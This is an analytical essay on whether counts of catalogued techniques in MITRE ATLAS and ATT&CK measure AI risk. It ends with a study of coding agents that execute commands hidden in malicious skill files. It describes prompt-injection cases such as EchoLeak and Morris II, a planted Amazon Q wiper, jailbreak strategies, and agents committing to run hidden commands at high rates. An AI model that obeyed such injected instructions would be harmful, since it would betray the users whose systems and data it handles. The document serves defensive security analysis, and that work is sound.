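# Counting known attack techniques as a measure of AI system risk

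## What is being counted, and what risk means

A catalogue of attack techniques is a public reference work that describes known ways to break into, steal from or manipulate computer systems, and groups them by the attacker's goal. One widely used catalogue is ATT&CK, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013 and released in 2015. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue organised the same way that covers attacks on AI systems such as image classifiers, chatbots, and agents, in which a language model operates other software on someone's behalf. ATLAS had grown to 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques by August 2026, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security vendor Expel.

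People often quote totals like these as a sign of danger. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) illustrates the "significant scale" of attacks on AI with an analysis of 500 recorded attacks, of which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% its data and 11.2% its deployment. The paper adds that many attacks go unreported. Whether such figures are relevant to risk at all depends on what was counted and what "risk" means, and writers are often imprecise about both.

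### Techniques, vulnerabilities, incidents and jailbreaks

A technique is one way for an attacker to reach a goal. MITRE calls the goal a tactic and uses tactics as category headings. In the example from MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an attacker wants passwords (the tactic is Credential Access) and gets them by dumping stored credentials from the operating system (the technique). Dumping them from one particular store in Windows is a sub-technique, a more specific version of the technique. A technique count is the number of techniques a catalogue lists, in total or under one tactic.

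A technique is not tied to a particular product, whereas a vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific piece of software. Public vulnerabilities usually have a serial number called a CVE identifier. For example, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. One carefully written email could make the assistant leak company data without the recipient clicking on anything.

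The AI Incident Database, an archive built from volunteer submissions, defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. It records incidents separately from press reports, and in March 2026 it had about four reports for every incident. A typical entry is a fraud that used a faked video of a chief financial officer and reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

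The smallest unit is the successful jailbreak, a single attempt that gets a language model to produce output its developer meant it to withhold, for instance by presenting a refused request as a scene in a screenplay. If a tester sends 200 such prompts and gets 30 forbidden answers, that is 30 successful jailbreaks and an attack success rate (successes divided by attempts) of 15%. All 30 fall under one ATLAS technique, LLM Jailbreak.

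Counts of techniques, cases and vulnerabilities do not convert into one another. An attack can take several steps, and each step can be a separate technique. Researchers at Zenity, a security company, built a customer-service agent and then tricked it into giving up an organisation's data. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, a page built on ATLAS data, lists 14 steps, 12 techniques and no CVE identifiers for this demonstration. The demonstration therefore adds 12 to a count of techniques used, one to a count of cases and nothing to a count of vulnerabilities. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* counts eight techniques in an attack on an Azure service by Microsoft's own testers, who logged in with a valid account, copied the model and its training data, and used them to prepare the attack.

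A single technique can also cover many attacks. The entry for Deepfake-Assisted Phishing in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) cites ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, including a voice-cloning fraud that reportedly took $35 million through a Hong Kong bank and a bank scam that failed. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and meant to make assistants favour those companies in later answers. It assigns all of them to the same two ATLAS techniques.

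One event can also appear on several lists without having hurt anyone. In July 2025 an intruder planted code in an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, to make the assistant delete users' files and cloud resources. The code contained a syntax error and never ran, and Amazon reported no effect on customers, but ATLAS records the event as an incident and it has a CVE identifier. ATLAS also counts as an incident a malware sample called Skynet, whose embedded instructions to AI malware scanners failed against every model the researchers tried. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) is an incident monitor's entry for a flaw that researchers had found and Microsoft had patched.

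### Risk, and three things people confuse with it

Risk here means likelihood combined with severity: how probable it is that an attack does harm, and how much harm it does. Where both have numbers, they combine into expected harm:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × harm per success

For a system that faces several techniques, the expected harm is the sum of this product over all of them.

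Exploitability is how readily an attack succeeds against a given system under stated conditions, so it affects the likelihood. Severity is the harm that follows if the attack succeeds. Defender priority is the order in which a defender with limited time should deal with threats, and it depends on the cost of repairs, which the formula does not include.

An invented online shop has two AI tools, a chatbot and an email assistant. Customers can talk the chatbot into issuing discount codes. Each year 1,000 people try, half succeed, and each success costs the shop $100. A hidden instruction in a message could make the email assistant send out the customer database, which would cost $500,000, but only five people a year try and one attempt in a hundred works. Although the database theft is far more severe, the discount trick is far more exploitable, and its expected harm is $50,000 a year, compared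 with $25,000 for the theft.

Suppose that stopping the discount trick requires sixty days of work to rebuild the chatbot, while an engineer can remove the email assistant's access to the database in one day. Removing the access should come first, even though its expected harm is half as large, because a day's work there removes $25,000 of expected harm and a day's work on the chatbot removes about $830. If removing the access took a year instead, the discount trick should be fixed first, even though exploitability and severity would be unchanged. What to fix first therefore depends on how long each fix takes as well as how much expected harm it removes.

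### What else moves the count

A number is a valid measure of something if it rises when that thing rises and otherwise stays the same. No real measure does this perfectly, so in practice its validity depends on how much of its change comes from the thing being measured. Much of the change in a count of known attack techniques comes from factors other than risk.

The count depends most clearly on how finely the editors split their entries. In July 2020 MITRE reorganised the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks. MITRE's *Updates* (2020) gives 266 techniques before the change, and 156 techniques plus 272 sub-techniques after it. The number of techniques therefore fell by 41%, while the total number of entries rose by 61%. A few of the entries described new behaviour, but most of the change came from MITRE merging, demoting or splitting old material. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and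 colleagues, 2018, revised in 2020), the catalogue's design document, lists among the aims of the reform to "reduce the number of techniques to a manageable level". That aim is sensible for a reference work but unrelated to how dangerous attackers are.

Counts under a single tactic are even less reliable. One technique can sit under several tactics, so the tactic totals can add up to more than the number of techniques in the catalogue. MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion in two in April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026). Elastic's customer guide, *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, notes that some techniques moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation instead, so those tactics gained entries without any new attack being invented. The October release restored a mobile-phone technique that MITRE had withdrawn several versions earlier (*Updates*, 2026).

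The count depends just as much on the editors' rules for inclusion. Strom and colleagues explain that a newly reported behaviour can become a technique, a sub-technique or extra text in an existing entry, depending partly on whether defenders would detect or block it differently. They call this editing "as much of an art as it is a science". Process injection, which hides malicious code inside a legitimate running program, became a technique, with its variants as sub-techniques. SQL injection, which sends malicious database commands through a badly secured web page, became a detail within a broader entry called Exploit Public-Facing Application. They also say that SQL injection turns up frequently in many kinds of web application, so a common attack can add nothing to the count.

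The number of known techniques also depends on research effort. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists fifteen new techniques and sub-techniques in the September release of ATLAS, nearly all about AI agents and retrieval systems, and credits the work on agents to a collaboration with Zenity. Cunningham (2026) describes a later project with industry that expanded the catalogue again. Both releases reflected closer study of agents rather than a sudden increase in their risk. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, illustrates the same problem in ordinary software by comparing two aircraft. One plane's mechanic has checked everything and found no problems, while the other's has ten years of notes on every fault she found and fixed. The first plane is safer by fault count, but most people would board the second. Because nobody knows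 the true number of flaws, it is impossible to tell from a high count alone whether the software is bad or the search was good.

Delay also affects the count. Strom and colleagues write that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and those that do take time to reach a catalogue. ATLAS added Deepfake-Assisted Phishing in April 2026, but the entry cites a May 2025 FBI warning about cloned voices of senior officials.

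The same entry shows why the evidence labels in ATLAS should be read with care. MITRE marks each technique as Feasible (shown in research), Demonstrated (shown on a realistic system) or Realized (used by a real attacker). This one is still labelled Feasible, although its references include ten incidents. Another delay in updating may explain this, or it may follow from MITRE's definition of Realized, which covers only attacks on AI-enabled systems and so excludes deceiving an employee on a video call. A reader who filtered the catalogue by Realized to find attacks with real victims would miss this technique.

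### Two systems, twelve techniques and two

Suppose attackers make 600 attempts a year against each of two invented AI systems, spread evenly over the techniques listed for it.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed techniques | 12 | 2 |
| Attempts per technique | 50 | 300 |
| Success rate | 1% | 80% |
| Harm per success | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected successes per year | 6 | 480 |
| Expected harm per year | $6,000 | $480,000 |

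System A has six times as many techniques as System B but one-eightieth of the expected harm. The count only determines how many products to add up, and the size of each product depends on the other rows. If an editor split each of System B's techniques into six, the two systems would tie on the count, but System B's expected harm would still be $480,000 a year.

The numbers in this example were chosen to make the system with fewer known techniques riskier, and other numbers would reverse the result. If each success against System A caused $80,000 in damage, the two systems would have equal expected harm, and above that figure System A, which has more known techniques, would be riskier. Counting works if every listed technique has roughly the same number of attempts, the same chance of success and the same damage. There is not much reason to expect this, since attackers who have a method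 that works four times in five have little need to try the others.

The table gives a base rate, which a catalogue usually lacks. A base rate is the share of a whole population in which something happens, and the 80% qualifies because it covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. The 53.6% that Krawczyk and colleagues quote is a share of recorded attacks, not a base rate for attacks on models, and it would be the same whether one model in ten was attacked or one in ten million. Microsoft's count of 50 hidden prompts also lacks a base rate. Knowing how common the practice is would require the number of "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft examined. Knowing the risk to users would also require the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as the number of times people clicked the buttons.

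### Why people count anyway

Base rates are hard to measure. Someone has to run hundreds of attempts against a system, or persuade companies to disclose attacks they would rather keep quiet, and the result may go out of date with the next model. MITRE's catalogue of techniques is free to use, and two people who count the techniques in the same version get the same total. Security managers who must report something every quarter therefore have reason to like technique counts.

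The list is also useful apart from its total. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's technology survey, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise, and suggests ATLAS to help work out what could go wrong. Strom and colleagues recommend ATT&CK for finding gaps in a company's defences and for comparing security products against a common set of behaviours, but warn that it is "not intended to provide a checklist" of things that all need attention. A team that has never considered that a shared document might carry instructions to its AI assistant can learn this from a single entry, however many others the catalogue has.

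## MITRE ATLAS: what a growing catalogue of AI attacks shows

ATLAS has 16 tactics, arranged roughly in the order of an attack, from Reconnaissance (finding out which AI systems a target uses) to Impact (doing the damage). Every technique belongs to at least one tactic. In MITRE's data file for July 2026, each technique has a description, a creation date, a maturity label and a list of the kinds of system it applies to. The file also links mitigations, or countermeasures, to the techniques they hinder. Each of its case studies lists the steps of one attack, with a technique and a tactic for each step.

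Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe how outsiders can submit new techniques, mitigations and case studies, and name sixteen companies that contributed to the latest round, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. The standard of evidence is lower than for ATT&CK, which collects techniques seen in real attacks. An attack that has only worked in an academic experiment can enter ATLAS with the label Feasible. This is reasonable in a young field, where defenders want to prepare before anyone is harmed, but the total therefore includes attacks that may never have occurred outside an experiment.

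### From 30 techniques to 101

MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), the release note for the launch of the ATLAS website, lists 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. Fourteen of the 16 tactics then in ATLAS, and several of the techniques, came directly from ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), MITRE added two case studies over the next few months, one on tampering with AI models inside Android apps and one on fooling an antivirus product, but no new techniques. The existing entries already covered what the researchers had done.

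According to MITRE, ATLAS contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies by September 2025. Two secondary sources give a later total of 84 techniques but date it differently. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, dates it to November 2025. *MITRE ATLAS: the adversarial threat matrix for AI systems*, a web guide from April 2026, dates it to February 2026 and also lists 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies.

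The creation dates in MITRE's own file fit November better. Of the entries still in the catalogue, 82 techniques and exactly 56 sub-techniques date from 5 November 2025 or earlier, and by the end of January the counts were 94 and 58. The same dates suggest that MITRE's September total was too low. By the end of that month, 73 of the current techniques were in the catalogue, seven more than the total MITRE announced. The September release added seven techniques, so MITRE may have published the total from before the additions. If so, the apparent jump from 66 to 84 in two months was partly a counting error.

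The July 2026 ATLAS file lists 101 techniques, more than three times as many as five years earlier, and 77 sub-techniques, more than four times as many.

### Is the growth caused by attackers?

Vectra AI says this growth reflects how AI threats are evolving faster. One way to test the claim is to check when the entries were added, so the table groups every entry in the July 2026 file by the year in its creation date.

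| Year created | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 28 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 |
| 2023 | 10 | 8 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | 43 | 19 |
| 2026 (to July) | 12 | 21 |

The dates are imperfect. MITRE counted 17 sub-techniques in October 2021, but 28 now have a 2021 date, so it probably backdated some. Entries that it has since withdrawn or merged do not appear. Still, the catalogue's growth does not seem to have accelerated steadily. It gained two surviving entries in 2024, 62 in 2025, and 33 in seven months of 2026, a slightly lower monthly rate than in 2025.

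The jump in ATLAS's size in 2025 came partly from a backlog of attacks from 2024. In March 2024, researchers presented Morris II, a malicious prompt that copies itself from one AI email assistant to the next. In August, Zenity planted an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot give its user an attacker's bank details when the user asked where to send a payment. MITRE added both case studies to ATLAS in March 2025, in the same week as 13 new techniques, all with the creation date 12 March. One of the 13 is LLM Prompt Self-Replication, which Morris II uses. A chart of the catalogue's size would therefore be flat for a year and then jump in one week in March, which reflects when MITRE's editors added entries much more than when attacks happened.

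Other parts of the growth have similar explanations. Of the 28 techniques dated after September 2025, ten have a counterpart in ATT&CK. These include listing the programs running on a computer, extracting its stored passwords and stealing login cookies from a browser. Criminals did all of these long before chatbots existed. ATLAS now lists them, with good reason, because an attacker may use them to reach an AI system, but they are not new threats.

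Much of the rest came from organised projects. Zenity's collaboration produced most of the September 2025 release. Secure AI, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began with its member companies in 2024, then helped to create more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, according to Cunningham and Dotter. They do not say when each entered the catalogue, but the July file contains 40 entries dated between October 2025 and April 2026, when that phase of the project ended. Secure AI could therefore account for most of the growth in those months. According to another web guide to ATLAS, seven techniques came from a single investigation in February 2026 into attacks on an AI agent called OpenClaw.

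The move to monthly releases, which Cunningham and Dotter also report, probably matters less. MITRE updated ATLAS only three times in 2024. Monthly releases get finished entries to readers sooner, so the catalogue grows faster while the backlog clears, but the schedule alone cannot sustain that growth.

Some changes remove techniques from the top level of the catalogue. In July 2026 MITRE created a technique called Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, with sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. The web guide had listed publishing poisoned agent tools as a separate technique in February, so one technique became a sub-technique without any change in what attackers do. MITRE numbers its techniques in sequence, and 15 of the 116 numbers up to the latest entry are now vacant, which the published total doesn't show.

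Vectra AI's claim does have some basis, however. Several of the newer techniques describe attacks that have happened and would not have been possible five years ago. Someone published a working email tool for AI agents that secretly sent the attacker a copy of each message. A hacking group known as APT28 used malware that asked a language model to write its commands. Another group hid its instructions to infected computers inside ordinary traffic to OpenAI's service. The project members would also say, fairly, that they worked on agents because they had started using them and could see the danger. Research effort and real threats are related, and a catalogue that had added nothing about agents since 2023 would be a worse guide to risk.

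If attackers were driving the growth, though, we would expect most new entries to come from real attacks. ATLAS marks 10 of the 28 techniques added after September 2025 as Realized (36%), compared with 35 of the 73 older ones (48%). Part of this difference must come from age, since attackers have had longer to use the older techniques. But researchers have only shown most of the recent additions to be possible, and the total would have grown by nearly as much if no attacker had tried anything new. The growth is good evidence that people are studying attacks on AI agents and modest evidence that attackers have used some of them. It is very little help in estimating how much damage AI attacks do, because it doesn't measure how often anyone attempts them or how often they work.

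### Four techniques against fifteen

The total for each tactic might still be informative, even if the overall total is not. The table counts all the techniques in the July 2026 file, excluding sub-techniques.

| Tactic | Attacker's goal | Techniques | Realized | Share Realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Resource Development | Prepare tools and accounts | 10 | 8 | 80% |
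| Initial Access | Get into the system | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| AI Model Access | Reach the model itself | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Execution | Run malicious code or instructions | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Persistence | Stay in the system | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain more permissions | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Credential Access | Steal passwords and keys | 7 | 1 | 14% |
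| Discovery | Explore the AI environment | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Lateral Movement | Spread to other systems | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Collection | Gather data worth stealing | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| AI Attack Staging | Tailor the attack to the model | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Command and Control | Communicate with hijacked systems | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Impact | Disrupt, damage or defraud | 9 | 4 | 44% |
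| **Sum of the rows** | | **111** | **51** | **46%** |
| **Distinct techniques** | | **101** | **45** | **45%** |

The rows add up to 111 because eight techniques are listed under more than one tactic. AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to use its tools for them, counts under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. Evade AI Model, which means getting a model to misidentify its input, counts under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. The repeated listings make sense, since an attacker might fool a face scanner to get into a system or a malware scanner to stay hidden. But comparing tactics by their totals counts the same behaviour up to three times.

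Defense Evasion has the most techniques of any tactic, with 15, while AI Model Access has four. But in eight consecutively numbered case studies, running from the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 to an attack on a maths website in 2023, AI Model Access appears seven times and Defense Evasion once. In these cases, the number of techniques under a tactic is a poor indicator of how much the tactic matters in attacks.

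These eight cases are a small sample and mostly concern image classifiers and malware detectors rather than agents, so the proportions could be quite different for newer attacks. The reason for the result is still likely to apply more widely. Almost every attack on a model requires some way to reach it, and there are only a few (using the product, calling the model through its programming interface, obtaining a copy, or controlling what its camera sees). Attackers have many ways to hide but can often do without any of them. The number of techniques under a tactic measures the variety of known methods, not how often attackers depend on that tactic. A defender who confused the two would give Defense Evasion nearly four times as much weight as AI Model Access, which would be a mistake in these cases.

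### What counts as one technique

Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips an AI system instructions that it then follows, is probably the best-known weakness of language models. ATLAS lists it as one technique with three sub-techniques: the attacker can type the instructions directly, hide them in material the system will read, or set them to take effect after a later event. Search Open Technical Databases, in which an attacker reads about how a target uses AI, also has three sub-techniques, covering journals, preprints and technical blogs. The two techniques add equally to any count of techniques or sub-techniques, even though reading a company's blog does no harm by itself.

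The catalogue counts jailbreaking as one technique, LLM Jailbreak, with no sub-techniques. The entry describes nine common strategies, including role play, fictional framing and encoding the request, as well as automated methods for finding new prompts and direct changes to a model's internal parameters. If MITRE replaced this entry with a separate technique for each of the nine strategies, Defense Evasion would grow from 15 techniques to 23.

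Credential Access, by contrast, lists similar techniques separately. Four of its seven techniques describe looking for passwords or keys that someone has left in a readable place: a computer's own files, an AI agent's configuration, the services the agent's tools connect to, or the documents that a chatbot searches for answers. The distinctions are useful to someone deciding where to look for exposed passwords, but the tactic would have four techniques instead of seven if the editors had combined these into one entry with variants, as they did elsewhere.

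Some entries describe the consequences of an attack rather than a method. External Harms has five sub-techniques: financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, harm to users and theft of intellectual property. MITRE needs somewhere to record these in its case studies, but a total that includes them overstates the number of attack methods.

Comparing ATLAS with other catalogues shows how much the count depends on the editor. Cisco's taxonomy of AI attacks has 112 subtechniques, compared with 77 in ATLAS, although both catalogue attacks on AI systems. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, will have ten entries however many attacks there are. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE. This is more than twice the number of techniques in ATLAS,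 but ATT&CK is older and covers more kinds of equipment, so the difference does not mean that a company's AI systems are less than half as risky as the rest of its network.

The editors may still have chosen well. A catalogue has to divide its material somehow, and separating attacks that have different remedies is often most useful to defenders. But the resulting entries are not equal units of any quantity.

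### Incidents and exercises

The best defence of ATLAS, which is partly right, is that no sensible reader uses the total alone, because the catalogue itself supplies better information. The case studies show which techniques people have used in practice, and the maturity labels separate real attacks from theory.

MITRE marks each case study as either an incident or an exercise, which is an attack by researchers or a company's own testers. Of the first 30 case studies by number, 7 are incidents and 23 are exercises, so a technique's frequency in the case studies mostly reflects what researchers like to test. The eight cases discussed above include two incidents and six exercises. The table shows how often some of their techniques appear, counting each sub-technique as an instance of its parent technique.

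| Technique | Incidents (of 2) | Exercises (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Craft Adversarial Data | 0 | 5 |
| Evade AI Model | 0 | 5 |
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | 0 | 4 |
| Verify Attack | 0 | 4 |
| Search Open Technical Databases | 0 | 3 |
| AI-Enabled Product or Service | 1 | 2 |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | 2 | 1 |
| LLM Prompt Injection | 0 | 1 |

The most frequent techniques, crafting a deceptive input and using it to fool a model, appear only in exercises. Both incidents involved a compromised supply chain, meaning attackers corrupted something the AI system depended on. In one, Twitter users sent the chatbot Tay abusive messages, from which it learned to produce abuse. In the other, in December 2022, an unknown attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. Computers that installed the package sent the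 attacker private files and login keys.

Two incidents are far too few to rank techniques, and adding a third could easily change the ranking. Between 2020 and 2021, a man wearing wigs used stolen identities and forged driving licences to get past the automated identity checks of the company ID.me, and collected at least $3.4 million in Californian unemployment benefits. ATLAS lists this under Evade AI Model, so real criminals use that technique too.

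Exercises also have more techniques attached, with an average of 8.5 steps across the six exercises and 3.5 across the two incidents. Researchers list more steps because they know everything they did, including their background reading, and write it all down. The PyTorch attacker left no such account, so that case study has three steps: the fake package, the search for files and the upload. If the number of techniques measured seriousness, a test in which MITRE's own staff fooled a face-recognition service with a printed pattern would be more than three times as serious as the PyTorch attack, which stole login keys from real developers.

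Classifying a case as an incident or an exercise also takes judgement. MITRE lists the exposure of source code at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, as an incident, although the people who found the misconfigured account system were security researchers. It lists the attack on the maths website as an exercise, although one man obtained a secret key from a live public service and made the service hang until its server restarted. He reported the problem afterwards, which is presumably why it counts as an exercise. If the two cases swapped categories, there would still be seven incidents, but "incident" would mean something different.

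### How far the maturity labels help

The labels do add information that the totals lack. Discovery has nine techniques, tied for third among the 16 tactics, but only one is marked Realized, which puts it joint last by that count. Credential Access has seven techniques, and again only one is marked Realized. A defender with little time could reasonably use the labels to postpone some of the techniques in these categories. ATLAS now has a filter for this, which Cunningham and Dotter suggest using to help prioritise between emerging and mature threats.

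The tactic with the most Realized techniques is Resource Development, with eight of its ten. These are preparations, such as opening accounts, acquiring software and renting servers. Real attackers do all of these things because any attack takes preparation. Most of it happens outside the victim's systems, where the victim can't see or stop it, so a high number of Realized techniques here gives a defender almost nothing to act on.

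A technique also needs only one real attack to be labelled Realized, and it can keep the label permanently. The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay would be enough to make Training Data Poisoning and Erode AI Model Integrity count as Realized, although it happened in 2016 and Microsoft withdrew the chatbot within a day. The label doesn't show how often or how recently attackers have used a technique.

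The labels also don't indicate severity. In one ATLAS case, two people in China hijacked the camera feed of a face-recognition system to get into a government tax service, issued invoices from a fake company through it, and collected $77 million. In the attack on Tay, the damage was mainly offensive tweets and embarrassment for the company. Either incident would qualify a technique as Realized.

Even the share of Realized entries depends on how finely the editors divide them. It is 45% for techniques but only 30% for sub-techniques (23 out of 77), partly because a broad category needs only one real example of any kind, while a narrow category needs an example of its own. LLM Prompt Injection is Realized, as is its sub-technique of typing the malicious instructions directly, but hiding them in material that the system will read is only Demonstrated. For a company whose assistant reads incoming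 email, the technique's label is therefore more alarming than the label of the sub-technique that describes its problem. MITRE could lower the overall share of Realized entries just by splitting more techniques.

The labels let a reader separate attacks that somebody has carried out from those that have only worked in tests, which is useful in a catalogue that deliberately includes both. They do not give the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm per success, so a count of Realized techniques has the same weaknesses as a count of all techniques, though it uses somewhat better data.

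Case studies sometimes include the missing numbers. The man with the wigs filed at least 180 false claims, and the authorities approved dozens of them, for a total of at least $3.4 million. That is roughly $19,000 per claim filed, including the ones that failed. This estimate of expected harm per attempt comes from the details of one case, not from the count of 101 techniques. It is rough and covers a single offender, and the company may since have improved its checks.

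## Malicious skill files in coding agents: success rates by attack category

ATLAS does not record how often its techniques work, so someone has to run the attacks before a count can be compared with success rates. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. These agents can load skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of task. Developers often download skill files written by strangers, and an attacker can hide a harmful command in one. Because the study breaks its results down by ATT&CK tactic, we can check whether attacks succeed most often in the categories with the most entries.

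### How the study worked

Yang and colleagues took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a library of small attack tests that security teams run on their own systems. They had six language models each write an innocent-sounding one-sentence description of every command, which gave 2,826 skill files. They used four models from OpenAI and two from other developers to check that the results did not depend on one company's writing style.

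The researchers put each file into a harmless software project and asked an agent to review the project's files and available skills, then build a simple web app. They tested two agents, Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen Code running Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Both could run any command without approval and had 120 seconds per run. Of the 5,652 possible runs, 5,629 produced a usable transcript.

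The study's main measure is the exploitability rate:

exploitability rate = successful runs ÷ completed runs

A run counts as successful if the agent wrote that it would execute the hidden command, whether or not it then did so. Three small language models judged each transcript by majority vote, and each had to quote a line as evidence. The researchers threw out votes based on invented quotes or misread refusals. They then counted as successful another 83 runs that the majority had voted against, because the agent had plainly committed to running the command.

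The judges agreed moderately well about Gemini but no more than chance would predict about Qwen, with one judge counting 22.4% of Qwen's runs as successes and another 94.8%. Qwen often mentioned the hidden step and then continued with the web app, without making clear whether it would run the command. To settle the disagreements, one researcher labelled 220 disputed transcripts without seeing the votes. This gave estimated success rates of 95.5% for Gemini and 70.9% for Qwen, close to the 96.1% and 74.0% from the full procedure. Qwen's overall rate is therefore probably about right, perhaps a few points too high. The paper reports no such check for individual tactics, so Qwen's rates in the table below are less certain.

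### Results by tactic

Each command had 12 planned runs (six descriptions, two agents), so dividing a tactic's runs by 12 gives its approximate number of commands.

| Tactic | Commands | Runs | Success rate | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 21 | 250 | 91.2% | 95.2% | 87.2% |
| Defense Evasion | 119 | 1,426 | 90.4% | 96.1% | 84.7% |
| Privilege Escalation | 78 | 932 | 86.6% | 95.5% | 77.7% |
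| Discovery | 80 | 956 | 86.5% | 97.1% | 75.9% |
| Credential Access | 52 | 623 | 83.6% | 97.1% | 70.1% |
| Execution | 45 | 536 | 83.2% | 97.8% | 68.7% |
| Collection | 16 | 191 | 79.1% | 97.9% | 60.4% |
| Persistence | 8 | 96 | 77.1% | 93.8% | 60.4% |
| Command and Control | 19 | 228 | 73.2% | 97.4% | 49.1% |
| Impact | 22 | 260 | 72.3% | 87.9% | 56.2% |
| Exfiltration | 11 | 131 | 67.2% | 95.5% | 38.5% |

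The combined rate of 67.2% for Exfiltration averages two very different rates. Gemini's is 95.5%, about normal for that agent, while Qwen's is 38.5%, by far its lowest for any tactic. Gemini's rates barely vary apart from a dip for Impact, so the order of the tactics in the combined column depends almost entirely on Qwen's rates.

Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen treats commands that use the network as outside the scope of a local coding job. This fits 74 of the 732 failed attacks on Qwen, in which the agent dismissed the hidden step as irrelevant to the web app. Gemini never did this. Both agents rarely refused explicitly on safety grounds, doing so in 112 runs in total, or 2%. If the explanation is right, Qwen's resistance to Exfiltration might disappear when the user's own task involves sending files somewhere, such as publishing a website. The study used only one task, so its results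 can't show whether this would happen.

### Do bigger categories have higher success rates?

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With *d* as the difference between a tactic's two ranks and *n* as the number of tactics, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

The table compares each tactic's rank by success rate with its number of runs in the study and the number of techniques MITRE listed under it for Linux before splitting Defense Evasion. Rank 1 is the highest, and tied tactics share the average of their ranks.

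| Tactic | Rank by success | Rank by runs | d² (runs) | Linux techniques | Rank by techniques | d² (techniques) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 1 | 7 | 36 | 10 | 9.5 | 72.25 |
| Defense Evasion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Privilege Escalation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 25 |
| Discovery | 4 | 2 | 4 | 26 | 1.5 | 6.25 |
| Credential Access | 5 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Execution | 6 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.25 |
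| Collection | 7 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Persistence | 8 | 11 | 9 | 18 | 3.5 | 20.25 |
| Command and Control | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 3.5 | 30.25 |
| Impact | 10 | 6 | 16 | 15 | 5.5 | 20.25 |
| Exfiltration | 11 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | **74** | | | **187** |

With 11 tactics, n(n² − 1) is 11 × 120 = 1,320. The two correlations are:

- Runs: ρ = 1 − (6 × 74) ÷ 1,320 = 0.66
- Techniques: ρ = 1 − (6 × 187) ÷ 1,320 = 0.15

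Success rates tended to be higher for tactics with more test runs, but were barely related to the number of catalogued techniques. The correlation with technique counts is about the same, at 0.19, when using MITRE's counts for all company systems instead of Linux alone.

The 0.66 correlation is the study's best evidence that counts are informative, but it is weak evidence. With 11 categories, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±0.62 about one time in twenty, and 0.66 is only slightly above that threshold. Its rough 95% interval is 0.1 to 0.9, compared with −0.5 to 0.7 for the technique count. Leaving out just one category, Initial Access, would raise the correlation from 0.66 to 0.84. The correlation also varies by agent, from about 0.67 for Qwen to 0.15 for Gemini.

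The number of runs reflects how many tests people wrote, so it isn't a technique count either. Red Canary, the security company behind Atomic Red Team, describes it as a community-maintained project. Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team* (2024) gives the project's main purpose as checking whether monitoring tools can detect an attack. Nobody chose the tests to match what attackers do most. One possible reason for the correlation is that commands resembling routine system administration are both easy to write tests for and easy to pass off as setup work.

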